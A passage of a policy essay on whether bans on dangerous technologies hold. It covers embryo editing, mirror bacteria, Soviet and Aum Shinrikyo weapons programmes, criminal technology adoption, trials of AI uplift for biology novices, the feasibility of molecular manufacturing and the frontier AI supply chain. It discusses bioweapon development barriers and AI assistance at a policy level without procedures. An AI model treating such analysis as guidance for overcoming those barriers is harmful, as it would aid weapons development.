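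Work on edited embryos may move abroad next. Since 2015 Congress has barred American regulators from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Preventive, a California company with about $30 million from investors, had been looking for countries that would allow its work, including the United Arab Emirates. The company said it would not try to produce a baby unless its research showed that the method was safe. If it does move, the restriction will have sent the work abroad, as critics of bans predict. A fertility clinic is easy to move because it needs only a small staff and ordinary equipment, and its customers can fly to it.

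Mirror life is a newer concern, and nobody has made any. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things build their proteins and DNA almost entirely from one form of each component. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism, and that few natural predators could eat it. It might then spread largely unchecked through people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to create one and funders not to pay for it, unless compelling evidence showed it would be safe.

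Some of those scientists had been working towards mirror cells and gave them up themselves, so this is relinquishment much as Joy imagined it. It is also fine-grained, because chemists may still make individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs. No government has announced a programme to build a mirror bacterium, but the scientists thought one was at least ten years away, so it is too early to conclude much from that. The best reason for optimism is that a mirror plague would threaten its makers too, which is the argument Yudkowsky and Soares make about superintelligence. But this would deter a government only if it believed in the danger, and the evidence so far comes from theory and from experiments with separate molecules.

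### Britain's Explosives Act of 1875

The act that Reynolds blamed for German missiles hitting London was mainly a safety law. It required licences for making, storing and selling explosives, but let people make small amounts of gunpowder for chemical experiments. This made it less sweeping than his passage in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* suggests.

The story is partly true. Enthusiasts founded the British Interplanetary Society in 1933, but the act prevented it from launching rockets, so it stuck mostly to theory. Germany had a more active amateur movement, and in 1932 the German army recruited one of its members, Wernher von Braun, who later directed the development of the V-2 missile. If Britain had allowed more amateur rocketry, it might have had a few more experienced engineers.

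The German army, rather than amateurs, developed the V-2. Michael Neufeld, who wrote a standard history of the programme, gives the central role to the army's ordnance office, which had the money and wanted a long-range weapon. By 1934 the German authorities had suppressed private rocket groups, partly to keep the army's work secret. Germany therefore had a stricter ban on private experiments than Britain for the ten years before the first V-2 hit London in September 1944.

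The British government started its own military rocket programme in the 1930s and used rockets against aircraft during the war. It chose bombers for attacking Germany, and they did far more damage to German cities than the V-2 did to London. The difference came from the two governments' spending decisions, and very little of it from an act about private explosives factories. The episode is not a case of relocation, continuation or leakage.

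A better explanation, which people often give, is that the 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's heavy guns and banned its military aircraft but did not mention rockets, so the army could develop them legally. This probably made rockets more attractive, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the German army was willing to break the treaty. The treaty also forbade poison gas, yet Zilinskas mentions that in the 1920s German and Soviet troops held joint exercises that included chemical weapons at a testing ground near the Volga.

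The German army took work forbidden by the Treaty of Versailles to the Soviet Union, which the treaty did not bind and which gained from German expertise. This is a much clearer case of relocation than anything Reynolds cites. The treaty also shows how a ban on some weapons can shift spending to others. Anyone drafting a ban on particular AI systems or molecular machines would have to ask what the same engineers could legally build instead.

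### Where bans held, and what nobody can count

Bans held best where governments had little interest in the technology or could get what they needed another way. The United States could give up biological weapons because it had nuclear ones, and South Korea could give up its nuclear weapons program because American troops were defending the country. But North Korea and Pakistan thought they needed nuclear weapons to survive, and export controls and diplomatic pressure only slowed them down.

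Bans also held better when the banned work needed something large, rare or conspicuous. Enriching uranium does, so governments usually had years of warning about nuclear programmes. The Soviet Union could hide dozens of germ-weapons facilities behind ordinary medicine and agriculture because growing bacteria needs nothing of the kind. Training a frontier AI model currently looks more like enriching uranium, but demand for AI is much stronger than demand for anthrax because AI is useful every day, not only in a war.

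Work moved abroad less often than critics of bans expect. The German army moved some of its work, and an embryo-editing company may do so, but both kept their funding and needed only a willing host. Most others outside the bans were already doing the work or had their own reasons to start. The critics have a stronger case about the danger once such work is under way. For more than a decade, the Soviet Union had a large germ arsenal that its enemies barely knew about. It never used the arsenal against them, but nobody outside the country could have been sure that it wouldn't.

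These cases are few, and each is peculiar in its own way. No leading power has ever given up a technology that it thought would decide who ruled the world, as many people now believe AI will. Cheating may also become harder to detect. Allison and Herzog think that governments still have the advantage over secret nuclear programmes, but that AI could erode it by supplying some of the expertise such programmes lack and by helping them hide. Their model illustrates how the balance might shift, but it doesn't predict how soon, because they chose its starting values themselves.

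Historians can count only the programmes that somebody exposed. The Soviet germ weapons programme stayed largely hidden for more than 14 years after the convention took effect, until a defector revealed it. Suppose that a well-hidden programme has a one in twenty chance of exposure each year. The chance that it is still secret after 14 years is then 0.95^14, or about 49 per cent. On that assumption, there could be roughly one undiscovered programme of that age for each one that has been exposed. The true figure might be far lower, especially for nuclear weapons, which are hard to build unnoticed and which most countries would eventually want to test or announce. A clean record is much weaker evidence that a country has kept its word on germ weapons than on nuclear weapons.

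## What terrorist and criminal groups have been able to build

The Soviet Union could hide its germ-weapons programme because it owned the institutes, paid the scientists and ran the police. A terrorist or criminal group has none of these advantages, but Reynolds and Kopel still expected terrorists to develop nanotechnology. No group is known to have tried, so the closest evidence comes from groups that set out to develop chemical and biological weapons themselves instead of buying or stealing them.

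### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more money and more scientists than almost any other terrorist group. It began as a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Olson 1999) puts its worldwide membership at 20,000 to 40,000 and reports one leader's estimate that it was worth about $1.5 billion. The cult sold courses to its followers, ran restaurants and a computer business, and took bribes from towns that did not want it nearby. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that the apocalypse was coming. After the cult's humiliating defeat in the 1990 parliamentary elections, he seems to have decided to start it himself.

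The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo worked on biological weapons on and off from 1990 to 1995. It had millions of dollars to spend on unconventional weapons, and the head of its biological program had done doctoral work in virology. Its members drove trucks with sprayers past the parliament, the Imperial Palace and two American naval bases. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, including cult members who accidentally exposed themselves. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* counts ten attempts by the cult, all of which failed.

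Its chemical programme did produce a weapon, the nerve agent sarin. In June 1994 the cult released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of three judges hearing a lawsuit against it, and in March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway. The two attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Olson describes a factory that the cult's engineers designed to make thousands of kilograms of sarin a year, fitted with first-rate equipment bought on the open market. An accident closed the factory in the summer of 1994, and the cult tried and failed to recruit Russian chemical-weapons engineers to help restart it.

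The best account of why the two programmes turned out so differently is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The team interviewed former members of the cult, some of them on death row. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, said at the launch of the first edition that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but that biology takes "a hands-on feel". The cult's chief biologist had experience with viruses, but he was trying to grow bacteria. Bleek thinks the cult probably never had a dangerous strain, and that if it had, it would probably have failed at a later stage.

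The cult's organisation also hindered its weapons programme. About a dozen leaders did most of the important work themselves, which kept the programme secret but shut out members with useful skills. The leaders exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, and nobody told him otherwise. The police were very slow to act, but they badly disrupted the programme by accident in 1990, when they arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult assumed that a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities.

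This record is not very reassuring. According to the study's summary, reprinted in Wittes (2011), *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, the cult kept going through accidents and failures until something worked, and early failures by such a group should be treated as a warning. Ten failures are also weaker evidence than they seem. If each attempt had an independent one in four chance of success, all ten would still fail about 6 per cent of the time (0.75^10). The actual attempts were not independent, because many shared the same mistakes.

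Later groups have done no better. Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and for a time taxed a population larger than New York City's. Peter Bergen writes in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) that it managed only crude chlorine devices and mustard gas weaker than what armies used in the First World War. Its predecessor, al-Qaeda in Iraq, set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. According to the CIA officer who led the hunt for the bombers, the explosions, not the gas, caused the deaths.

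The anthrax letters of October 2001 killed five people in the United States, more than all of Aum's germ attacks. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a researcher in the American government's biodefence laboratories. If the FBI was right, the attacks drew on a legal programme. They would then support Joy's fear of what such programmes put within reach, but they are not evidence that an outsider could build such a weapon from scratch.

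### Why money and recipes were not enough

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation at George Mason University, examined past programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, and concluded that a programme can fail even when it has the information and the experts. Her 2015 book of the same name describes bioweapons development as slow and expensive work that seldom achieves what its sponsors expected, however much they spend.

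Her explanation starts from tacit knowledge, the practical skill that Libya lacked when it tried to use the Khan network's centrifuges. Living organisms vary and react to small changes in handling, so written instructions leave out a lot that matters. Much of the skill also belongs to a team rather than to any one member. It takes years to develop and can disappear when the team breaks up. A programme therefore needs a stable team whose members talk to each other and whose managers allow it.

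A group in hiding has trouble providing any of that. It moves when it thinks the police are close, keeps its members apart for security, and recruits for loyalty. Aum fits this description well. Even legitimate scientists, who work in easier conditions, have the same problem. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* notes that repeating one well-known virus experiment was slow and difficult even for virologists who knew the system.

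Forecasters who ignored this obstacle have a poor record. After Aum's attack and the other alarms of that period, several prominent people predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with such weapons within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) examined these predictions roughly 25 years later. Graham Allison was the best-known of the forecasters, though his later work on AI and nuclear proliferation is much more measured.

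The best objection to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is that people can learn tacit knowledge, as biologists do. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* recounts the sociologist Harry Collins's argument that even using a bread machine requires tacit knowledge. If chemistry requires it too, then Aum's chemists must have learned enough to kill 20 people, despite working in secret and under a leader who made their work harder. Bleek similarly attributes the cult's biological failures as much to its own bungling as to the difficulty of the task, so a calmer group might do better.

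Technology also changes how much skill a job requires. A procedure that took a specialist months in 1990 may now be sold as a kit or a mail-order service. Cold War programmes therefore can't show how hard the same work would be with 2026 tools.

Much of her argument still holds despite this objection. A group that learns by trial and error needs years and makes noticeable mistakes. When Aum sprayed its material from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993, neighbours complained about the smell and the police took samples, but did not test them until after the subway attack. A more alert force would have had almost two years to prevent that attack.

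### Smugglers and ransomware gangs

Criminals who work for profit have a much better technical record. In 2000 Colombian police found a half-built submarine about 30 metres long in a warehouse near Bogotá, along with documents in Russian. It never sailed, and traffickers have had more success with a simpler craft, a fibreglass boat with ordinary diesel engines that sits so low in the water that patrols have trouble seeing it. In 2019 one of these crossed the Atlantic to Spain with about three tonnes of cocaine. In July 2025 the Colombian navy seized an uncrewed one carrying a Starlink satellite antenna, which had been on sale for only a few years.

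Mexican cartels and Islamic State have both attached explosives to drones that anyone can buy. Islamic State's quadcopters became a serious nuisance to Iraqi troops in the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017. The group was also working on chemical weapons in those years, but its chemists produced little of military value.

Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files and demand money to release them. Two cryptographers, Adam Young and Moti Yung, described the modern form of the attack in 1996, but it became a large business only after Bitcoin gave criminals a convenient way to collect ransoms. Many gangs now rent their software to other criminals for a share of the ransom, so the person who breaks into a hospital's computers doesn't need to know how to write the program that locks the files. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that victims paid about $1.25 billion in ransoms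 in 2023. One gang, Conti, employed salaried programmers, managers and recruiters, according to its chat logs, which leaked in 2022.

All these groups could buy most of what they needed on the open market. They also found out quickly if what they had built worked, because they could see whether a boat arrived or a victim paid. Each success funded the next attempt. A boat that costs a million or two can carry a cargo worth about a hundred million, so a trafficker can lose several and still make a profit.

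Aum had equipment and money but lacked useful feedback. When a release harmed nobody, the cult could not easily tell which of many possible faults was to blame, and it could hardly ask an outside expert. Traffickers and ransomware gangs can practise, and so they acquire the tacit knowledge that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers so important. Many ransomware gangs also have the stable organisation she describes, because they work from Russia, where the authorities have mostly left them alone as long as they attack foreigners. Unlike Aum, they do not have to hide from the local police.

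Each of these groups relied mainly on technology that boatyards, drone makers or cryptographers had already invented. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, quoted in CTC Sentinel, say that terrorists "are not technological pioneers in the conventional sense ...". Most terrorists do not adopt new technology, because guns and vehicles are reliable and easy to get. In 2016, a gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters killed.

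The argument about bans therefore depends heavily on whether a dangerous technology has already become a cheap product. If it hasn't, past cases give little reason to expect a terrorist group to finish developing it after states and companies stop, and they support Howard's view that terrorists would have to steal from a field that others had built. Once the technology is a cheap product, a group may need only a few years, or a few months, to put it to use.

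### How much AI helps a beginner

AI might weaken this barrier by giving a group an expert adviser that is always available and would not report them to the police. In June 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI warned that some AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about difficult laboratory procedures. But such questions test explicit knowledge, and Aum struggled mostly with tacit knowledge.

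The largest public trial of this point took place in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Everyone worked alone, with no teacher, in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers assigned harmless tasks that together represented the skills they were worried about.

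Only four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. People with AI got further on average. On the task where they had the clearest advantage, 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without AI, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Their range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

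Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which is what one would expect if their main obstacle was not knowing what a procedure looks like when done properly. Over the weeks, the AI users also lost faith in AI's helpfulness, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

AI made much more difference to work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared how novices did on computer-based biology problems with and without AI. With AI, their average accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, and on one virology test from 5.1 to 27.7 per cent. They often matched or beat human experts. Overall, accuracy was roughly three and a half times as high with AI. The study's figure of 4.16 is larger because it compares odds.

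Together, the two studies suggest that in 2025 AI removed much of the barrier of explicit knowledge but only a little of the barrier of tacit knowledge. But developers have since replaced the models tested in the laboratory trial with much stronger ones. Some of the participants failed because the AI gave them wrong advice, such as recommending materials that would not work, and a better model would make fewer of those mistakes. It still could not give users manual skill, although a model that watched through a camera and corrected them as they worked might come close to a human teacher. Nobody has published a trial of that size with the models of late 2026.

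The trial also differs from a real plot because its participants had a good laboratory ready for them, which a group in hiding would have to build or find. But they were students working alone for eight weeks, while Aum kept trying for five years. A group with one trained biologist and plenty of time might gain more from AI than 77 beginners did, or it might gain less, because it would already know much of the information the AI could provide.

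AI may matter most by easing the trade-off that hurt Aum, between keeping the secret and finding people with the right skills. Every recruit is a possible informer, so Aum's leaders did the work themselves and did it badly. If they could have asked an AI for help, they would have needed fewer people. Groups may already be learning to use AI. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, who said the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, according to CTC Sentinel. But Islamic State had also sent people to teach them in person.

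## Whether outsiders could develop molecular manufacturing in secret

Nobody can buy or steal a nanofactory today, because none exists. An outsider who wanted one would have to finish inventing it, and no terrorist group has ever invented a major weapon. Once somebody had built the first nanofactory, an outsider might only need to steal one. Secrecy would also be easier, because the outsider would perhaps have to hide only a box the size of a microwave oven rather than years of research.

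### From moving atoms to machines that build machines

The basic tool is the scanning probe microscope, which holds a sharp needle close enough to a surface to sense and move single atoms. In 1989 IBM researchers used one to spell out the company's name in 35 xenon atoms. The atoms stayed in place only because the surface was cooled to a few degrees above absolute zero.

The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), the US review that found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, describes several later experiments that made stronger bonds. One group used a probe to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction. Another covered silicon with a single layer of hydrogen atoms and removed chosen atoms with an electric current, leaving a pattern that lasted at room temperature. Australian researchers then used this method to put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places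 in a silicon crystal.

All this happened on flat surfaces. GiveWell, a charity evaluator then working with Open Philanthropy, interviewed Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who moves atoms with these microscopes. According to *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014), nobody had yet built a three-dimensional object one atom at a time while controlling the path of every atom. Researchers knew too little about the atoms at the tip of the microscope's needle, and they needed better ways to correct mistakes and to see what they were building.

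Speed is an even bigger problem. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. A microscope that placed one atom every second would take about 1.6 million billion years to assemble a gram, which is more than 100,000 times the age of the universe.

Drexler's answer is to use vast numbers of much faster machines. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015*, he imagines parts spaced a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) apart moving past a molecular device at ten centimetres a second. The device could then carry out 100 million reactions a second, which he cuts to one million to be cautious. If each reaction added one atom, making a one-kilogram object in 10,000 seconds would still take about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices. Nobody could make that many one by one, so the programme has to produce machines that build more machines.

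Drexler's route begins in water, rather than with a microscope, using a kind of printer that assembles itself from biological molecules. Its head would uncover chosen spots on a surface, and building blocks drifting in the liquid would stick there. The printer would make parts for more capable machines, which would make parts for still better ones. These machines would gradually take over moving the building blocks, until the process could work without liquid and handle hard materials such as diamond.

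The few experts disagree about this route. Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, doubted that soft machines could lead to hard ones, according to Open Philanthropy. Moriarty preferred the microscope route and thought silicon more promising than diamond. An outsider who wanted a nanofactory would have to choose a route without knowing whether any of them works, whereas Pakistan and North Korea knew that an atomic bomb was possible and roughly how others had made one.

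### What cheap microscopes prove

Reynolds claims that the work would be easy to hide, largely because the microscopes are cheap and often homemade. He was right about the price. ETC Group's *The Big Down* (2003) put a basic atomic force microscope, one type of probe microscope, at about $175,000, which a drug gang could afford. One company, Veeco, had almost 90 per cent of the market for the high-resolution instruments. Governments might have limited access by controlling Veeco's sales, but laboratories could build their own microscopes.

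But "homemade" is a little misleading. One of the two articles that Reynolds cites for it is on the website of Wilson Ho, an American physicist whose group was one of only two that Moriarty singled out for using a probe to join atoms and molecules into new molecules. A microscope built by a group like that is homemade only in the sense that specialists built it for their own use.

The bigger weakness in Reynolds's argument is that a programme can be expensive even if the tools for its early experiments are cheap. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938 with equipment that fits on one table. The Manhattan Project, which turned the discovery into a bomb, employed more than 100,000 people.

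Even Chris Phoenix, the most optimistic forecaster in the field apart from Drexler, did not think amateurs could build a nanofactory soon. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), he thought that hobbyists with a well-planned starting project might be building objects a thousandth of a millimetre across within five years, but that a nanofactory would take too many resources and too much coordination. Drexler likewise said the work needs many disciplines organised around a single engineering goal, which small laboratories do not provide.

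The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Roadmap* (2007) gives some idea of the range of skills needed. It was only a plan, but its contributors and workshop participants came from several universities and at least four American national laboratories. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about tacit knowledge applies even more strongly here than it did to germ weapons, because no team anywhere has experience building a nanofactory.

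Money may be less of an obstacle. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly expand the research field, and one leader of Aum Shinrikyo said the cult was worth ten times that. But Jones's estimate doesn't cover the cost of a finished factory, which Open Philanthropy listed among its unanswered questions.

A government could assemble the people, but the experts disagree about whether it could do so unnoticed. Phoenix thought a secret state project might succeed in as little as ten years, and that outsiders might not notice anyone missing from the scientific journals because the project would not need the most famous physicists and chemists. Adam Marblestone, then at MIT, thought people would notice. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Adam Marblestone on August 27, 2014* (2014), he pointed to the gaps such a project would leave in chemical shipments,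 research budgets and scientists' time. He also thought secrecy would make the project inefficient, because early progress depends on lucky discoveries. His example was DNA origami, a method of folding DNA into chosen shapes, which a central plan might never have produced.

The Soviet germ-weapons programme is a difficult case for Marblestone, because a closed state hid dozens of facilities for years and learned a great deal from American publications. A secret nanotechnology programme could likewise read other researchers' papers without publishing its own, so it might not miss many of the lucky discoveries. But if most countries obeyed a research ban, few such papers would be published. Reynolds did not consider this effect, which would slow an outsider's work even if inspectors never found the laboratory.

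Reynolds's claim that distinctive equipment would appear too late to save a ban depends on how long the later stages last. Phoenix expected one intermediate stage alone, when machines would still be too slow to make anything large, to last five to ten years. If he is right, inspectors would have time to learn what to look for, but they would still need access to the building.

### Whether anyone could build one

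An outsider might also spend a decade on something that cannot work. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, said that the self-replicating robots Drexler imagined were "simply impossible to make", according to Reason's *The Smaller the Better*. His best-known argument was that a machine would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms around a reaction, but there would be no room for the fingers and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers and that living cells already build things with molecular machines. Smalley answered that cells work in water, with a chemistry that cannot make steel or a silicon crystal.

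In the probe experiments, a single tip drove some reactions, so Smalley's fingers are not always necessary. A bacterium can copy itself in 20 minutes, so a molecular factory that reproduces is certainly possible. But neither fact shows that anyone can build a dry factory that makes engines and computers.

The National Research Council's committee thought that people might easily build strongly bonded three-dimensional structures, but only with tools that "do not yet exist". Someone can use a computer model to show that a structure would be stable without knowing how to make it. The committee also warned about errors, which simple self-assembly cannot correct. If one part in a million goes in wrongly, a device with a thousand parts will almost always be sound, but one with a million parts will be flawless only about 37 per cent of the time, and one with ten million only about once in 22,000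 attempts. Any serious programme would need to find and discard bad parts at every stage.

The committee compared Drexler's work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket. Tsiolkovsky was right, but it took 54 years and the resources of a superpower to put the first satellite into orbit. The committee also compared Drexler's work with studies of space elevators, which nobody has built.

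So far the cautious forecasts have done better. In The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), Phoenix had "very little doubt" that molecular manufacturing would arrive within three decades and thought it might take only ten years, but it did not arrive in ten. In 2014 Marblestone thought serious dangers from it were extremely unlikely within a decade, and he was right. Moriarty's optimistic guess was that microscopes might slowly build very small three-dimensional objects in about 30 years, or around 2044. None of these forecasts allowed for AI that could do much of the research.

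### The field in 2025 and 2026

Most of the relevant work today has other goals, such as quantum computers and medicines. Zyvex Labs in Texas sells a machine that draws patterns less than a nanometre wide by removing hydrogen atoms from silicon. In late 2025 Australian researchers reported that they had made an 11-qubit quantum processor by placing phosphorus atoms in silicon. Their processor builds on the work the National Research Council described.

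The work of CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, is closer to Drexler's idea. In 2025 a team there, with Freitas and Merkle among its dozens of members, reported progress on identifying the atoms at the tip of the needle. The team covered a silicon surface with specially made molecules and used them to image the tip. One type of molecule could also reliably pull a single hydrogen atom off the needle. A nanofactory would need many reactions of this kind, and this one took a company with a large specialist staff.

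AI has helped more with the wet route. David Baker, whose laboratory designs proteins not found in nature, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with two Google DeepMind researchers whose AI predicts the shapes of proteins. In 2025 Baker's group published new enzymes designed with AI. Drexler had told Open Philanthropy that soft molecular machines are difficult to design but fairly easy to make, while hard ones are easy to design but nobody can make them yet. AI has made the soft ones much easier to design. A small team can now design a protein on a computer and order the DNA for it, which makes the early stages cheaper and easier to hide. But the team would still lack the tools to build in diamond.

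Chemists have made other kinds of molecular machines, and three chemists shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester reported a machine that moved along a molecular track, picking up amino acids and joining them in order. It took many hours to do what a cell does in less than a second. None of these groups has announced a machine that can build more machines.

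A secret programme could also design the later machines on computers before anyone has the tools to build them, which Phoenix calls designing ahead. This needs no special laboratory, and better AI makes it easier. If the designs were ready when the first crude factory was built, the first dangerous one could follow much sooner than the history of the field suggests.

### After the first working factory

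If a factory can make another factory, its copies can make copies too. Suppose each factory takes a day to copy itself, far longer than the hour Phoenix and Treder thought possible. The table compares this design with one in which only the original can make factories.

| Day | Every factory copies itself daily | Only the original makes factories |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 21 |
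| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 31 |

The numbers in the middle column could not keep growing for long. If each factory weighed ten kilograms, a billion of them would need ten million tonnes of material, along with the energy to process it. But a thousand would be enough for a criminal group, and would need only about ten tonnes. The raw materials would be simple compounds of common elements such as carbon and nitrogen, so governments could not control them as they control uranium.

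This is why several writers expected one stolen factory to be enough to create a black market. Mike Treder, in IEET's *A Time to Prepare*, thought small nanofactories would be "very easy to smuggle" and that an illegal trade would be almost impossible to stop. The Kurzweil Library's *Dealing with future nanotech dangers* summarises a similar warning that factories would probably be portable and easy to duplicate. Both warnings come from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Phoenix and Treder founded, so they amount to one opinion. The reasoning is sound if the stolen factory can make anything, including an unrestricted copy of itself.

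A thief who broke the software lock on Phoenix and Treder's controlled nanofactory could use it to make almost anything. Drexler suggested a more restricted factory that could make only a narrow range of products. A thief would find it very hard to convert into an unrestricted factory without tools that were already as capable as one. Freitas (2006) adds in *Molecular Manufacturing* that people could get the broad benefits of the technology without factories that copy themselves.

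A manufacturer could combine these ideas by letting factories multiply inside a guarded site and shipping only factories that cannot reproduce. The manufacturer would get what the middle column of the table describes, and a thief outside would get neither, because he would not have the original. Guards would then have to protect a few sites instead of every kitchen that has a factory. The arrangement would fail if somebody stole one of the guarded factories or if a renegade state built its own.

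No manufacturer could keep its success secret for long, and the news would also help rivals. Reason's article predicted that other countries and companies would start crash programmes as soon as they knew that assemblers were possible. Something similar happened after Hiroshima, when every government learned that an atomic bomb would work. Rivals could learn a good deal from the products on sale as well.

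### The moratorium that nobody adopted

In January 2003, the ETC Group called for a global moratorium. It asked governments to stop the commercial production of new nanomaterials, such as the tiny particles in some sunscreens, while the world evaluated the risks. It also said that work on molecular manufacturing should not proceed "even in the laboratory" without broad public understanding and assessment.

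The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, Phoenix and Treder's organisation, quickly replied in *Shutdown of nanotech irresponsible and dangerous, says CRN* (2003) that a global shutdown would drive research underground and could lead to a dangerous black market. Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute said that it would leave development to "the bad guys". Both replies assume that somebody underground could build a nanofactory, which is the least certain step in the argument.

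No global moratorium followed. In July 2004 the ETC Group was still complaining about a "glaring lack of regulatory oversight", according to *Nanotech* (2004). US federal spending on nanotechnology grew from $270 million in 2000 to $774 million in 2003, and to more than $1.5 billion in the 2015 budget.

Very little of this money went to molecular manufacturing. In 2014 Phoenix put spending on it at around $1 million a year, assuming nobody had a secret project. He said leaders of the wider field had turned against molecular manufacturing because they feared talk of its dangers would cost them funding. Marblestone thought many scientists had avoided it to protect their careers. The leading countries had mostly given up the technology that worried Drexler and Joy, without passing a law against it.

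No outsider is known to have pursued molecular manufacturing. Marblestone said in 2014 that it was not a known priority of any government. Freitas cites a 2004 article by the columnist Lev Navrozov about research on molecular weapons in China, but no such programme has come to light. Terrorist groups have used guns, explosives, chemicals and germs instead. Outsiders evidently do not pursue every technology that rich countries neglect, even when its supporters say it could lead to world domination.

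This is weak evidence about what would happen under a ban. The leading countries neglected molecular manufacturing largely because their scientists thought it impossible or very distant, and scientists elsewhere read the same journals. Outsiders may have stayed away because the work was difficult or because they did not believe in it, and we cannot tell which from the record. A programme could also exist in secret, as the Soviet one did.

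A worldwide ban could suggest to outsiders that the great powers expected molecular manufacturing to work, since governments seldom forbid something they think is impossible. Phoenix thought that many more people would enter the field once it was generally agreed that the technology was feasible. Outsiders would be most tempted to develop it after some laboratory had shown one molecular machine building another. Before then, a ban would be easier to keep, but governments would have little reason to adopt one.

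## Whether outsiders could train the most capable AI systems

Unlike nanofactories, frontier AI models are known to be possible. Several companies train new ones every year, and some publish a good deal about how they do it. The main obstacle for an outsider is getting the hardware, since training takes many thousands of specialised chips that very few companies can make.

### From the chip factory to the finished model

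The supply chain starts with ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits on silicon. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field (2026). AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which keeps the processor supplied with data, and three companies in South Korea and the United States make nearly all of it. Barnett points out that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature, so a state that loses these suppliers cannot quickly replace them, however much it spends.

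The chips then need a building and a power supply. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chips, money and electricity going into AI, reports in *The finances of AI* that a data centre drawing one gigawatt costs $38 billion to build. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The group also finds that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

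Skilled people are the other large expense. In a 2024 study of frontier models, Epoch AI found that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of development costs, hardware for 47 to 67 per cent, and energy for 2 to 6 per cent. Scher (2026), one of the four people who drafted the 2025 treaty, writes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that tens of thousands of people might be able to contribute to frontier research.

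The most expensive training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023, according to Poleg's chart of Epoch AI data in *The price of the frontier*. This figure includes electricity and wear on the chips during the run, but not the chips' full price, because their owner can use them again. An outsider who cannot rent chips has to buy them all before training.

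The final run is also a small part of the work, because developers first try out ideas, generate training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final runs of the models it released. Spending has since grown sharply. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company plans to spend up to that amount on computing.

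Companies behind the frontier spend far less. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, spent $141 million and $216 million on research computing in a year. Denain and Wu suggest that such companies can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip many of the experiments. MiniMax's accounts fit this theory but Z.ai's do not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. If the theory is right, outsiders could approach today's frontier cheaply. But once the leaders had stopped, an outsider that wanted to go further would have to pay for its own experiments.

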